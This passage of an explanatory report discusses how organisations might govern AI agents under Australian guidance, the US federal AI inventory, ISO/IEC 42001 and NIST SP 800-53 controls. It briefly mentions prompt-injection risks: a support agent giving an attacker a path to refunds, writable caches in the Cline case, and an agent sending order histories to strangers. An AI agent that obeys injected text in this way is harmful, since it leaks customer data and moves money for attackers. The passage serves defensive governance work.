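The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they also suggest considering whether to simplify or abolish the process instead of using an agent. The shop could, for instance, put a refund form on its website and have ordinary code check the order.

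The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", so it isn't clear whether the support agent would qualify. On an ordinary reading of those terms it would not, because it reads customers' personal data, and one of the agencies' own examples of harm is an agent that sorts support tickets and gives an attacker a path to refunds. A risk manager might still call it low-risk because each refund is small.

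The shop could pass by limiting the agent to answering questions about delivery times and returns from a public help page, and having it hand everything else to an employee. This would avoid most of the damage but give up most of the savings. The agencies recommend starting this way and granting more access in stages, using evaluations to decide when to expand or withdraw it. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself.

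The blanket advice fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies write that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence, and many of the practices they recommend concern high-impact actions. An organisation that followed the advice strictly would need few of those practices. The advice makes more sense as a default for organisations that can't yet show that their controls work, a group that probably includes the shop.

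### The federal AI inventory and ISO/IEC 42001

US federal agencies keep public inventories of their AI uses. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires most agencies to update theirs at least once a year. The memorandum treats a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the EU AI Act, the classification depends on how a decision affects people. A benefits agency's agent would probably be high-impact if its recommendations were a principal basis for deciding claims, even if it could take no other action, while an agent that refunded small museum fees probably would not be, whatever else its credentials allowed it to access.

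The inventory's fields reflect that purpose:

- **Identification:** the name of the use, the agency, the stage of development and the supplier.
- **Purpose:** the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs.
- **Data:** the data behind the system and whether it includes personal information.
- **Safeguards for high-impact uses:** testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals.

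The public federal inventory has no field for what an agent can change, send or run, or for whether outsiders can write to what it reads. It does record whether a system has an authority to operate, the formal security approval for federal systems. The documents behind that approval may describe the system's permissions, but a reader can't use the public inventory to find agents exposed to prompt injection.

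ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a process for assessing and treating AI risks, assessments of how systems affect people, and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Its controls include documenting the data, tools and computing resources that an AI system uses. This documentation could naturally include a permission inventory, but the standard doesn't prescribe one. Because the certificate covers the management process, a supplier's certificate would suggest that somebody is responsible for assessing the agent's risks, but the shop couldn't learn from it what the agent can reach.

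### Whether extending existing tools is enough

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to manage agents within established security frameworks because they consider AI systems fundamentally IT systems. The Cline case supports this approach. One of the measures NIST lists under AC-4 is checking write permissions before a system accepts information from another domain. The nightly release workflow contained no language model, so applying this check required no new theory of AI risk, and doing so would have raised the question of who could write to the workflow's cache.

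Existing frameworks also already have owners, budgets and audits, while a separate AI register would need new ones. At the October event that MeriTalk covered, officials and suppliers mostly proposed familiar measures: least privilege, monitoring, and controls outside the model. The Department of Agriculture's security lead wouldn't let an agent inherit his own access rights, which is an ordinary use of least privilege.

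Much of the case against only extending existing tools also comes from the agencies' guidance. The agencies write that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents, and that standards for agents are immature. They consider it insufficient to analyse components one at a time, because security risks often come from interactions between them. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that examines a whole system, including the people in it. CM-8 and most registers start from a list of components or separate risks, so they are weakest at identifying risks that come from interactions.

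The two positions are closer than they sound. SP 800-53 lets an organisation write its own inventory fields and flow rules, so the shop can record every fact it needs. The missing fields are still a gap in practice, because a reviewer must already know what to record. A reviewer who thought of Copilot as read-only could have completed CM-8, AC-6 and RA-3 in good faith without mentioning image addresses.

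The shop can write its own one-page overlay without waiting for NIST to close that gap. Under CM-8, the overlay would record each agent's permissions, who can write to the sources the agent reads, and which programs use what it changes. Under AC-4, it would include the flow table. Under RA-3, it would require a new assessment whenever any of those entries changed.

NIST's single-agent overlay will be a good test of the argument for extending existing security tools. If it requires rules about untrusted text, organisations that already use SP 800-53 will get the missing fields without a new framework. If it only recommends least privilege and leaves the AC-4 policy blank, a supplier could comply fully and still sell the shop an agent that sends order histories to strangers.
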